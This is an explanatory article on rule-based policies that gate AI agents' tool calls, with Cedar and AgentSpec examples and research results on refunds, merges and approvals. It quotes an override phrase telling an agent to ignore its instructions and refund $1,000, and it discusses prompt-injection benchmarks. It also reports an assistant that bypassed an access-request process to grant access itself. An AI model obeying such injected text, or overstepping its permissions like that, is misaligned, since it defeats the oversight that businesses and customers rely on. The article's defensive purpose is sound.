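# Conditional policies for AI agents' tool use: refund limits, test-gated merges and required security approval

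## What do these policies say, and what are they for?

A conditional policy for an AI agent is a set of rules that lets the agent take some actions alone, forbids others, and requires a person's approval for the rest. Businesses write such policies because language models, the technology behind chatbots, now issue refunds, cancel orders and rewrite software as well as answer questions. Their mistakes can therefore mislead people or move money.

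An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent when its model controls the work by deciding on the next step, picking a tool for it and recognising when the task is complete. This definition excludes simple chatbots. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies abroad, similarly describes agentic systems as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

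### Tool calls and decisions

A language model on its own only produces output, mostly text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request with a name and arguments, such as refund(order 4471, $80). Ordinary software reads the request and passes it on, in this case to a payment service. The software can check the request against a policy before any money moves.

For each call the policy returns one of three decisions. Allow means that the call runs at once. Deny means that it does not run. Require approval means that the call waits for a person; in OpenAI's documentation for developers, the model can still choose the action, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. Products use their own names for these. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of a platform for developing software, has Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. In *Agentao* (2026),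 a paper on software for running agents, the middle option is PROMPT and the whole scheme is a function:

$$\text{decision} = D(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}, \text{policy})$$

The state is the system's state at the moment of the call, and it can change the decision. Two identical calls for an $80 refund can get opposite decisions if one customer has verified her identity and the other has not.

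Unlike a plain on-off setting, a conditional policy can treat two uses of the same tool differently. A GitLab administrator chooses one mode for each tool. If a shop treated its refund tool that way, a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund would get the same decision, and the shop would have to either approve every small refund by hand or let every large one through.

### Three policies and five cases

Two of the policies below concern code. Programmers usually change a program on a branch, a line of changes kept separate from the shared copy. They then open a pull request, which proposes those changes for others to test and review. Merging the pull request makes the changes part of the shared code. Automated tests are small programs that run the software and check whether the result is correct; a test might enter a wrong password and fail if the login succeeds. An agent can do much of this work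 itself. GitHub, the code-hosting service, says its Copilot cloud agent changes code on a branch and runs tests in its own temporary environment.

The three policies are illustrations:

- REFUND: The agent may refund up to and including $100 to a customer with a verified identity. A larger refund to a verified customer waits for approval. An unverified customer gets no refund from the agent.
- MERGE: The agent may open a pull request, which may merge only when the required tests pass.
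- SECURITY: Any change to authentication code, the code that decides who may log in, also needs two approvals from the security team.

Here is what they return in five cases.

| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $80 refund, verified customer | Allow | The identity check is in order and the amount is below the limit. |
| $80 refund, unverified customer | Deny | Without verification the amount makes no difference. |
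| $100 refund, verified customer | Allow | The limit includes $100 itself. |
| $250 refund, verified customer | Require approval | The identity check is in order, but the amount is over the limit. |
| Pull request that passes its tests and changes login code | Require approval | The tests satisfy MERGE; SECURITY still demands two approvals. |

The $250 request reaches a person, but the agent refuses the $80 request because the customer hasn't verified her identity. A supervisor would know no more than the agent does about who is asking, and judgement about the refund can't replace an identity check. The customer can still verify herself and try again, or go to a human employee, since REFUND only limits what the agent may do.

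The agent can issue the $100 refund without approval because the policy allows refunds "up to and including" that amount. If the shop had written "under $100", the same request would have to wait for approval, and requests for such a round amount are probably common.

In the login case, two rules apply to one action. MERGE returns allow and SECURITY returns require approval, so the policy needs a way to combine them. The usual cautious approach is to apply the stricter decision. ai-tool-guard's *Policy*, the documentation of a small library for checking tool calls, ranks deny above require approval and require approval above allow. Under this ranking, a pull request with failing tests is denied even if the entire security team approves it.

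### The parts of a conditional rule

A fully stated conditional rule specifies an actor, an action, an object, a condition and a decision. If the decision is to require approval, the rule also specifies a person who may give it.

| Part | REFUND, large amounts | MERGE | SECURITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The support agent | The coding agent | Anyone, agent or human |
| Action | Refund | Merge | Merge |
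| Object | A customer's payment | A pull request | A pull request that changes authentication code |
| Condition | Verified customer, amount over $100 | Required tests pass | Applies to every such change |
| Decision | Require approval | Allow; otherwise deny | Require approval |
| Approver | A member of the shop's staff | None | Two members of the security team |

*Set up two-party approvals*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, describes the commercial feature most similar to REFUND. An administrator picks an action, such as creating a refund, and can add conditions on the amount, the number of requests within a given time, and the actor, which may be a team member or an API key (a program's login credential) tagged as an agent's. The administrator then chooses "require approval" or "block" and names the reviewers. Stripe holds refunds by agent-tagged keys for approval by default,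 so a shop that wants its agent to refund $80 without approval has to loosen the rule.

SECURITY has an even closer match. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* includes an example rule that requires two reviews from the security team before any change to authentication files is merged.

Other systems divide the rule slightly differently. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets developers set conditions on who is calling, which tool, which resource and what input. Conditions can also cover earlier events in the same session, such as whether an approval came before a transfer. Developers write these conditions in policy languages, which are formal notations that a machine can check. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses three main parts: a trigger (the event that activates the rule), a check (the condition) and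 an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is not a verified family member, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm.

In that example, the approver is the same person who gave the order. GitLab's approval card likewise goes to the user. Asking the user to confirm is useful for catching misunderstandings, such as a payment to the wrong Bob, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants something he shouldn't get. A customer who has talked a support agent into a $250 refund will confirm it. For REFUND, "approval" therefore has to mean approval by someone on the shop's side.

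The way products collect approvals can also weaken a policy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, found that the most common type in production lets the user make one approval last for the session or permanently, as with an "always allow" button. Each click expands what the agent may do without asking. A supervisor who clicked such a button on the first $250 refund could unintentionally remove the $100 limit.

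### Least privilege and separation of duties

These rules draw on two old principles of computer security. The first, least privilege, means giving each user or program only the access that its task needs. The definition in *least privilege*, from the US standards body NIST, explicitly covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits an agent well. A support agent that handles refunds needs a refund tool, but not a tool that changes the shop's bank account. If it lacks the second tool, nobody has to write a condition for it. GitHub applies the same idea to code by letting its Copilot cloud agent push changes to only one branch.

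The principle matters whoever is at fault, as a dispute over outages at Amazon's cloud division shows. The Financial Times blamed AI coding tools for the outages. Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption and, GeekWire reported, attributed it to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), an error it said could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. Even if Amazon is right, a role's access rights limit the damage that any tool using it can do, which is a reason to keep them narrow. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use.

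Separation of duties means that nobody approves their own request. According to NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, the aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity by one person acting alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government standard, lists fewer errors as another benefit.

When an agent is involved, it is less obvious whose request is being approved. GitHub bars the Copilot agent from approving or merging pull requests, and the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it as if a colleague had written it. Stripe users cannot approve their own requests either, but in an account with only one member, Stripe treats the agent's key as an independent actor, so the owner can approve the agent's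 requests. Both rules suit the risks involved, because a sole trader has no reason to steal from herself and mainly needs protection from the agent's mistakes, while a company's shared code also needs protection from its developers.

A separate approver also has to judge independently. In *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, one agent ran a small shop in the company's office and a second, acting as chief executive, ruled on its requests to treat customers leniently. The second agent granted about eight times as many of these requests as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This was one informal trial with 2025 models, and many of the customers were employees playing tricks, so the ratio should not carry much weight. The weakness is still plausible,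 because whatever persuades one copy of a model has a good chance of persuading another. How well human approvers do is a separate question.

### What the rules guard against, and what they cost

REFUND guards against the agent's errors and against manipulation by customers. If the agent misreads $80 as $800, the call waits for a person. Manipulation can be crude, like the message in OpenAI's guide that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. It can also be friendly persistence, which Anthropic's employees used to buy tungsten cubes from the shop below cost in the first phase of Project Vend. REFUND does not depend on detecting either kind. Even if a customer has completely fooled the model, a $1,000 refund still needs approval if the customer is verified and fails if not. REFUND is weakest below the limit, where a verified customer with a convincing false story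 can get up to $100 per call.

These policies delay honest people. A verified customer with a fair claim to $250 waits for a reviewer, and under Stripe's system a request that nobody approves expires after 14 days. An honest customer who cannot verify her identity gets nothing from the agent.

MERGE guards mainly against error, since tests catch changes that break what used to work. It also gives some protection when text the agent reads has misled it. GitHub warns that users can hide messages in the issues (task descriptions) and comments its agent works from, a form of prompt injection, so it filters out hidden characters. If a planted instruction gets past the filter and the resulting code breaks a required test, the merge fails. Harmful code that passes every test will still merge. MERGE needs no reviewer and adds little burden beyond the time the tests take to run.

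SECURITY is meant to prevent damage that nobody notices. A flaw in login code can let an intruder in while customers log in as usual. Tests tend to miss such a flaw unless somebody anticipated it, so the rule requires two specialists to read the change. It is the most burdensome of the three rules because it covers any change. Even a spelling correction in an authentication file needs two members of the security team, just as a new password system does, and the pull request waits until both have time to review it.

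None of these rules covers what an agent tells people. Amazon's retail site had several outages in early 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon disputed the reporting. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, the error entered the system through the engineer, so a policy on the agent's tool calls would not have stopped it.

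Vendors and governments both accept that human approval should cover only some actions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that requiring a person to approve each automated test run protects against security risks but slows work down, and that administrators can turn the requirement off. According to TechInformed, the Australian guidance, released jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), asks for human approval of actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends sending large refunds to a person "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". On that view, $100 is a starting limit that a shop could raise once it has a record of how the agent behaves.

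## How is a refund limit written so that a machine can check it?

A program can't apply REFUND's $100 limit for verified customers as worded. The program needs a field to read, a number to compare it with and a result for every possible call. Such a rule can be written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed and uses in AgentCore.

### From a tool call to a decision

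AgentCore sends tool calls through a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway combines each call with the caller's login token and builds a request from four pieces:

- The principal is whoever is making the request, as identified by the token.
- The action is the tool being called.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context holds the arguments of the call, such as the amount.

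Other facts in the token, such as a user name or a role, become tags on the principal. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the difference between tags and context matters because the model writes the arguments and can get them wrong, but it can't alter the token. For REFUND, the result of the identity check therefore belongs in a tag, since the agent could fill in "verified" itself if the result were an argument.

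A Cedar policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", names a principal, an action and a resource, and may add conditions. The order of the policies makes no difference. If no policy matches a request, Cedar denies it. So if a shop adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool, which is safer than allowing it by default. If a forbid policy matches, Cedar denies the request even if a permit policy also matches, so an unconditional forbid on the refund tool works as an emergency stop.

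### Amazon's refund example

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from two requirements: only a user called John may process refunds, and no refund may exceed $500.

| Cedar | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit(` | This policy allows something. |
| `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` | The caller has logged in with a token. |
| `action == …"RefundTool__process_refund"` | The call is to the refund tool. |
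| `resource == …"gateway/refund-gateway"` | It comes through this particular gateway. |
| `principal.hasTag("username")` | The token includes a user name. Reading a tag that isn't there may cause an error, so the policy checks for it first. |
| `principal.getTag("username") == "John"` | The user name is John. |
| `context.input.amount < 500` | The amount is below 500. |

The requirement was "$500 or less", but the last line tests for an amount below 500. A refund of exactly $500 therefore matches no permit policy, and Cedar denies it. Replacing `<` with `<=` fixes the error.

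This mistake errs on the safe side, because John has to refuse a legitimate $500 refund. If the requirement had been "under $500" and the code had used `<=`, the shop would have paid a refund it meant to refuse. Either mistake is easy to overlook because the code is valid and does something sensible, and only a request for exactly $500 reveals the error.

### What the English leaves open

Correcting the comparison settles one question about "up to $100", but there are several others.

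A refund limit needs a clear unit. The refund tool in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* takes the amount as a whole number of dollars, so an agent has to round a refund of $100.40. If it rounds down to 100, a refund that a person should have reviewed passes as within the limit. Cedar has no floating-point numbers but supports decimals with up to four places. Counting in whole cents is simpler, and a $100 limit becomes 10,000. The currency needs its own field too, since 100 yen is worth less than a dollar and 100 Kuwaiti dinars are worth several hundred dollars.

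Another question is what the amount includes. If a customer returns a $95 coat, she may also have paid $7 for shipping and $8 in tax. If the limit applies to the price of the coat, the agent can refund her without approval. If it applies to everything the shop pays out, $110, she has to wait for approval. The total is the better choice if the aim is to cap what the agent can lose. A partial refund raises a similar question. When the shop gives back $60 on a scratched $300 table, REFUND as worded applies to the $60, but a manager might have meant the value of the order.

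The sentence also doesn't specify whether the $100 limit applies per call, per order or per customer. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar checks one request at a time. Cedar therefore enforces the limit per call, and a $250 claim passes if it is split into refunds of $100, $100 and $50. A limit per order or per customer needs a record of earlier refunds.

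Two refund policies that agree on every complete request can differ when a call omits the amount. If the policy permits refunds when the amount is at most $100, a call with no amount matches nothing and fails. If it permits all refunds and forbids those above $100, the call may be allowed because the prohibition doesn't match it, so the first version is safer.

### REFUND in Cedar, and how to ask a person

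With those choices made, the part of REFUND that the agent may carry out alone could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("identity") &&
  principal.getTag("identity") == "verified" &&
  context.input has currency &&
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
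  context.input has cents &&
  context.input.cents > 0 &&
  context.input.cents <= 10000
};
```

It assumes that the customer's token carries the result of the identity check, and that "cents" is the total the shop pays out.

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so a verified customer's $250 refund is simply denied. To send it to a person instead, the shop can give the agent another tool, such as request_refund, which moves no money and only adds a request to a queue for staff. A separate permit policy lets the agent call that tool under the same conditions, except that it requires `cents > 10000`. An employee who agrees to the refund then makes the payment under her own login. She would need a rule that permits this, and AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* includes one of that kind, which lets only managers and directors approve decisions above $100,000. However, nothing makes the agent file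 the request, and if it doesn't, the customer is refused without the review promised in the policy.

AgentCore now also lets a policy depend on earlier events. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, developers write its policies in Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds such conditions. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a sale of the same stock and number of shares was approved within the past hour. A shop could likewise require an approval that matches a refund's order number and amount. Because the agent itself calls the approval tool, the tool has to send the request to an employee and return her answer. The condition checks only that a matching approval exists, so one approval would also cover an identical refund ten minutes later unless the shop limited the number of refunds. Approvals can stay valid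 for at most 24 hours, and only within the session in which the agent obtained them.

In AgentSpec, asking a person is part of the language. Wang and colleagues provide four enforcement steps: stop the action, ask the user to inspect it, have the model examine its own plan, or run some other action. The approval half of REFUND needs only a few lines:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger Refund
check identity_verified  over_100_dollars
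enforce user_inspection
end
```

A companion rule would stop refunds to unverified customers. The "user" here would have to be an employee. AgentSpec also lacks Cedar's default denial and intervenes only when a rule's conditions hold, so a shop that forgot the companion rule would refund unverified customers. The boundary question remains too, because a programmer has to write the function over_100_dollars with either `>` or `>=`.

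### Rules drafted by a language model

Few shop managers will write Cedar, so AgentCore also accepts rules in English and converts them to Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced this feature for general use in March. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises stating who may do what and when, replacing words like "reasonable" with a figure, and adding brackets to "A or B and C", which has two meanings.

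A language model drafts the policy, which then goes through two automatic checks. One compares the draft with the list of tools and their arguments, and catches rules about tools that don't exist. AWS's own integration guide has this kind of mistake. Its policies refer to a target called RefundTarget, but the code that sets up the tool calls it RefundTool. If nobody noticed, the permit policy would never match and every refund would fail. The guide's emergency stop uses the same wrong name, so it wouldn't work either.

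The other check, Cedar Analysis, translates the policies into mathematical formulas and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. One of AWS's examples permits refunds when the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible; the rule should say "or". Another permits bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. In a third, one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids them below $500, so Gold customers never get a refund. By default, AgentCore rejects a policy if either check finds a problem, though developers can switch the analysis off. AWS reports that this process significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

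None of these checks would catch the $500 slip, since `< 500` and `<= 500` are both reasonable rules. Cedar Analysis can show that one version of a policy is more permissive than another, but a person still has to know which one they wanted. InfoQ notes that a policy set with conditions that depend on earlier events loses the formal analysis.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the preview version of Greenlight, a newer AWS service in which a model drafts policies from a company's procedures and logs of past calls. The service flags conflicting rules, and before staff accept a change, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. This could expose an error in how a rule treats a refund for exactly the limit, provided the records include such a refund and staff check the results.

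Wang and colleagues tested such drafts by having o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, write AgentSpec rules for robots. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous (precision), but they caught only 71% of the hazards (recall). A refund policy with gaps of that size would seem to work in daily use until someone found one.

### NOMOS: compiling a whole policy document

The most detailed account of what goes wrong comes from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a paper about a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. It works in four steps:

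1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to pick each condition from a fixed list and name the tools that the rule blocks. The compiler runs this step five times.
3. Ordinary code checks every proposed rule against the tools and their arguments, repairs or discards the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
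4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

A gate then applies the rules to each call in about three microseconds, without a language model. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed has no effect.

The checks in step 3 were essential. One retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that point. Exempting those two tools fixed the problem. An airline rule about confirming changes would also have made customers say yes before the agent could look up a flight's status.

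Faults of this kind affected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every airline call.

A rule can also pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Their test flags a rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in such conversations,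 so it would miss a boundary error, which affects only the few requests exactly at the limit.

They tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, and counted violations with separate, hand-written rules.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
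| Retail: data-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Violations fell sharply. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. It also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, which is mostly a good sign because most of the original changes broke the policy.

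Of the 40 violations left in retail, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go. The gate allows any call that no rule blocks, so nobody gets a warning when the compiler misses a clause. Cedar denies calls by default, so a missing permission causes a refusal that somebody complains about.

Yu and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or files is meant to hijack the agent. In its banking tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, though in 8 of 288 trials the agent still sent an unwanted payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. In tasks set in Slack, an office chat program, the gate cut the share of completed tasks from 90.5% to 14.3% with no attack under way. Its rules accepted only recipients and links that the user had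 named, but office work often involves people and links that the agent finds by reading. This should be less of a problem for refunds, because the money normally goes back to the card used to pay.

These results need independent confirmation because the three authors work for the company that built NOMOS, wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, and have not released the compiler.

### When the policy itself is ambiguous

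The 66.3% violation rate without the gate in the table depends on how one sentence in the airline's policy is read. The policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any action that changes a booking, but a single yes to a list of three changes could confirm only one of them or all three. Yu and colleagues used the strict reading, in which it confirms one. On the lenient reading, in which it confirms the whole list, the rate for the same conversations is 36.8%. In retail, the gate raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 6.8 points on the strict reading and by 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero, on the lenient one.

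A review by a different language model didn't settle the question. Its verdicts differed from those of the hand-written rules on 77 of 160 calls. The model made factual errors in 30 of those cases, but 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly about how much a "yes" covers and what the agent must list beforehand.

Ambiguity also caused wrong refusals. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked the tool for changing flights. Customers use the same tool to upgrade their cabin, so the gate blocked upgrades too, even though another part of the policy allows them.

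A compiler can't resolve such questions because the document doesn't contain the answers, so the policy's owner has to decide. For example, REFUND leaves open whether the agent may try again if an employee approves a $250 refund and the payment fails. In NOMOS, the first attempt uses up a confirmation, so when a booking failed on a formatting error, the gate blocked the retry. That rule is sensible for refunds, because a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through.

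### Testing the rule

Tests are the easiest way to check whether the code matches the intention, but only if they use the right values. AWS's tutorial tests a limit of $1,000 with refunds of $500 and $2,000, and its integration guide tests a limit of $500 with $450 and $750. Both sets of tests would pass with either `<` or `<=`, because neither includes the limit itself. The table below gives a fuller set for REFUND, with amounts in cents. "Require approval" means that the refund tool refuses the call and request_refund accepts it.

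| Identity | Amount | Currency | Expected decision | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 9,999 | USD | Allow | A limit of 100 cents instead of 100 dollars |
| Verified | 10,000 | USD | Allow | `<` instead of `<=` |
| Verified | 10,001 | USD | Require approval | Rounding to whole dollars |
| Unverified | 9,999 | USD | Deny | "Or" instead of "and" between the conditions |
| Unverified | 10,001 | USD | Deny | No identity condition on request_refund |
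| No record | 9,999 | USD | Deny | Treating a missing identity check as a passed one |
| Verified | Missing | USD | Deny | A prohibition that a missing amount slips past |
| Verified | 9,999 | Missing | Deny | Assuming dollars |
| Verified | 9,999 | EUR | Deny | Comparing numbers without their currency |
| Verified | 0 | USD | Deny | `>=` instead of `>` at the lower end |
| Verified | −5,000 | USD | Deny | No lower limit, so that a "refund" might charge the customer |

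## How does the rule know who is verified and what has already been refunded?

REFUND in Cedar compares a tag with the word "verified" and an amount with 10,000 cents. Both comparisons can be correct and the refund still wrong, because someone else may be using the customer's name, or the customer may already have had two refunds that week. The shop must decide where the verification status and refund history come from and who can change them.

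### Three sources for "verified"

The word "verified" could reach the policy in three ways:

- The agent writes it into the tool call.
- The customer types it into the chat, for example "I confirmed my identity this morning".
- The login service records it after checking a password, a code or a passkey.

Only the login service's record should satisfy REFUND, because neither the agent nor the customer can write to it. An agent that believes an impostor will report him as verified, so the agent's claim adds no evidence. The customer's statement doesn't either, since an impostor would type the same sentence as an honest customer.

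NOMOS also ignores the agent's claims, but it accepts the customer's own statement as evidence of consent, because only she can say whether she agrees to an exchange. Her statement can't establish her identity.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts behind a decision by how the system obtains them. Ordinary code computes some facts from structured records. A language model extracts others from text by choosing among fixed values, and code can then combine facts of both kinds. REFUND's identity condition is a computed fact. A combined condition such as "verified, and the parcel arrived damaged" is weaker, because a language model has to extract the second fact from the customer's complaint.

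The policy service itself should also check the login record. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that checks agents' actions before they take effect. Each request carries a credential, such as a signed login token. FORGE's policy service verifies the credential with the identity provider and rejects the request if verification fails, so the software running the agent can't invent a customer.

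### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse its powers without any attacker. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to grant the access itself.

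In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone or something steers into using its powers for the wrong party. A refund agent can easily become one if it holds a payment key that works for every order in the shop. For example, a stranger who has found Maria's order number could tell the agent that he is Maria and wants the money on a new card. If the agent believes him, the payment service receives a valid key and a valid order number, so it pays, and the log shows only that the agent made a refund.

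The remedy is to send the customer's identity with each call, separately from the agent's. Biometric Update points to two existing standards for this. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user under its own name, with both identities on record, and Rich Authorization Requests can limit a permission to one action on one resource. The shop must still decide what a customer may ask the agent to do, because neither standard covers that.

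### What the verification record should contain

A status of just "verified" leaves out most of what the shop needs to know, so a usable verification state has at least five fields. The values here are examples, and the half-hour limit is a choice rather than a standard.

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer 8812 | Using one customer's check for another customer's account |
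| Method | Passkey | Treating knowledge of an email address as equal to a passkey |
| Time of check | 14:02 | Relying on a check made before the customer reported a stolen password |
| Session | Chat 5530 | Carrying the check over to a chat that someone else opened |
| Expiry | 14:32 | Paying a person who finds the chat still open that evening |

The Cedar rule can keep its single tag if the login service adds it only for the current session and the token expires when the check does. A shop that requires a passkey for some refunds but accepts a password for others needs a separate tag for the login method.

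Agents take somewhat longer when a permission lasts for only one session. Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule that required a group of agents studying drug side effects to get fresh approval in each agent session before using data from the US drug regulator. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. In another 15 trials, FORGE blocked 40 such requests, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All the final answers were correct with or without enforcement, but enforcement raised the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

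The shop should repeat the check before issuing a refund that had to wait for a person's approval. In Vuppala's design, the service that carries out an approved request reads the details from the stored request, ignores the agent's account of it, and confirms that the user is still eligible. For a $250 refund approved the next morning, that means checking that the order hasn't been refunded since the request was made. The customer's login, which lasts half an hour, will have expired by then, so the shop has to decide whether the check she passed when she made the request is enough.

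### Verified customers and other people's orders

Identity verification confirms that the customer is Maria, but not that order 4471 is hers or that the shop owes her anything for it. REFUND as worded covers neither point, so a verified customer could ask for $80 on a stranger's order and satisfy the policy.

The shop can easily check who owns an order by comparing the customer on the order with the customer in the verification record. One of FORGE's retail rules, as printed, blocks a call whose user ID differs from the authenticated customer's. But a refund call that contains only an order number has no user ID to compare, so it needs a rule that looks up the order's owner.

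Whether a customer is entitled to a refund also depends on whether they paid, whether the goods came back, whether the return period is over, and how much of the price the shop has already returned. Most of these facts are in the shop's database, but the reason for the claim often isn't, and a verified customer can lie about a broken vase. The rule also has to check where the money goes. FORGE's retail policy sends refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. In tests on τ²-bench, it blocked 24 calls with a wrong refund destination and 18 for missing authentication. In all of these cases, the agents had the shop's policy in their instructions.

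### Three refunds of $90

Because the $100 limit applies per call, a verified customer who asks for $90 on three occasions gets $270 without anyone's approval.

The shop can add a second limit: the agent may refund no more than $200 to one customer in any 30 days, and anything beyond that waits for approval. If *a* is the amount requested and *R* is what the customer has already received in the past 30 days, the agent may pay alone only when both conditions hold:

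$$a \le 100 \quad\text{and}\quad R + a \le 200$$

| Day | Request | Already refunded | New total | $100 limit only | With the $200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $0 | $90 | Allow | Allow |
| 8 | $90 | $90 | $180 | Allow | Allow |
| 15 | $90 | $180 | $270 | Allow | Require approval |

The agent now pays $180 instead of $270, and could still refund another $20 on its own. The new limit is a stateful rule, because the decision on the same $90 call depends on earlier events.

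The 30-day limit is also ambiguous. If "30 days" means a calendar month, a customer can collect $200 on the 31st and another $200 on the 1st. A rolling window prevents that. The shop must also decide whether employee-approved refunds count towards the total. If they do, then for a month after an approved $250 refund for a broken table, the agent can't refund the same customer a $5 delivery charge. If the limit is meant to cap what the agent can lose unsupervised, only the refunds it made alone should count.

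A per-customer refund limit works only as well as the shop can tell customers apart. Someone with ten accounts has ten limits and can get $2,000. Requiring a passkey on every account doesn't help, because a passkey proves that someone controls an account, not that they have no others.

### Simultaneous calls and repeated calls

The $200 limit can fail even when the formula is right. Suppose the customer has already received $90 in refunds, then opens two chats and requests another $90 in each. Both calls look up the total before either payment goes through. Each adds $90 to the existing $90, gets $180 and passes, so the shop refunds $270 in total.

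Agents also send several calls at once even when the customer hasn't tricked them into it. The policies in τ²-bench allow one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues found more than one call in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, and in a fifth of the retail ones. Whether these calls overlap depends on the software that runs them, but a refund limit shouldn't rely on them running one after another.

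Retries cause a different error, the duplicate refund. The payment service may pay $90 and then lose its connection before it can confirm. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer gets $180. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request count only once. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

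A refund service can prevent both errors in four steps:

1. Give the claim an identifier and store it before contacting the payment service.
2. In a single database operation, check that past refunds, current reservations and the new amount together stay within $200, and reserve the new amount. A second call then has to wait for this operation to finish and finds the reservation.
3. Send the payment with the claim's identifier as the idempotency key.
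4. If the payment succeeds, turn the reservation into a refund. If it definitely fails, release the money. If no answer comes, keep the reservation and send the same request again.

The shop's software should create the key, because if the model creates a new one for each attempt, the software can't recognize retries. The key also shouldn't be just the order number and amount. If two $30 mugs from one order break, the customer may be owed two identical refunds, and the software would mistake the second for a retry and not issue it.

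Biometric Update recommends a test that works equally well here. The tester saves the request, simulates a timeout before the answer arrives, repeats the request, and confirms that only one exists. For REFUND, the test should also confirm that the customer's 30-day total rose by $90, not $180.

### Languages for order and totals

Besides Amazon's Dogwood, three research systems from 2026 let a rule depend on earlier events.

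| | Sapien | FORGE | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps track of | The agent's place in a permitted sequence, and earlier results | Which events may have influenced an action | How sensitive each file is, and what the agent has read |
| Verify before refund | Yes | Yes | No, it checks shell commands rather than refund calls |
| A $200 total | Yes, if a tool supplies past refunds | Yes, if the shop's database supplies past refunds | Not yet |
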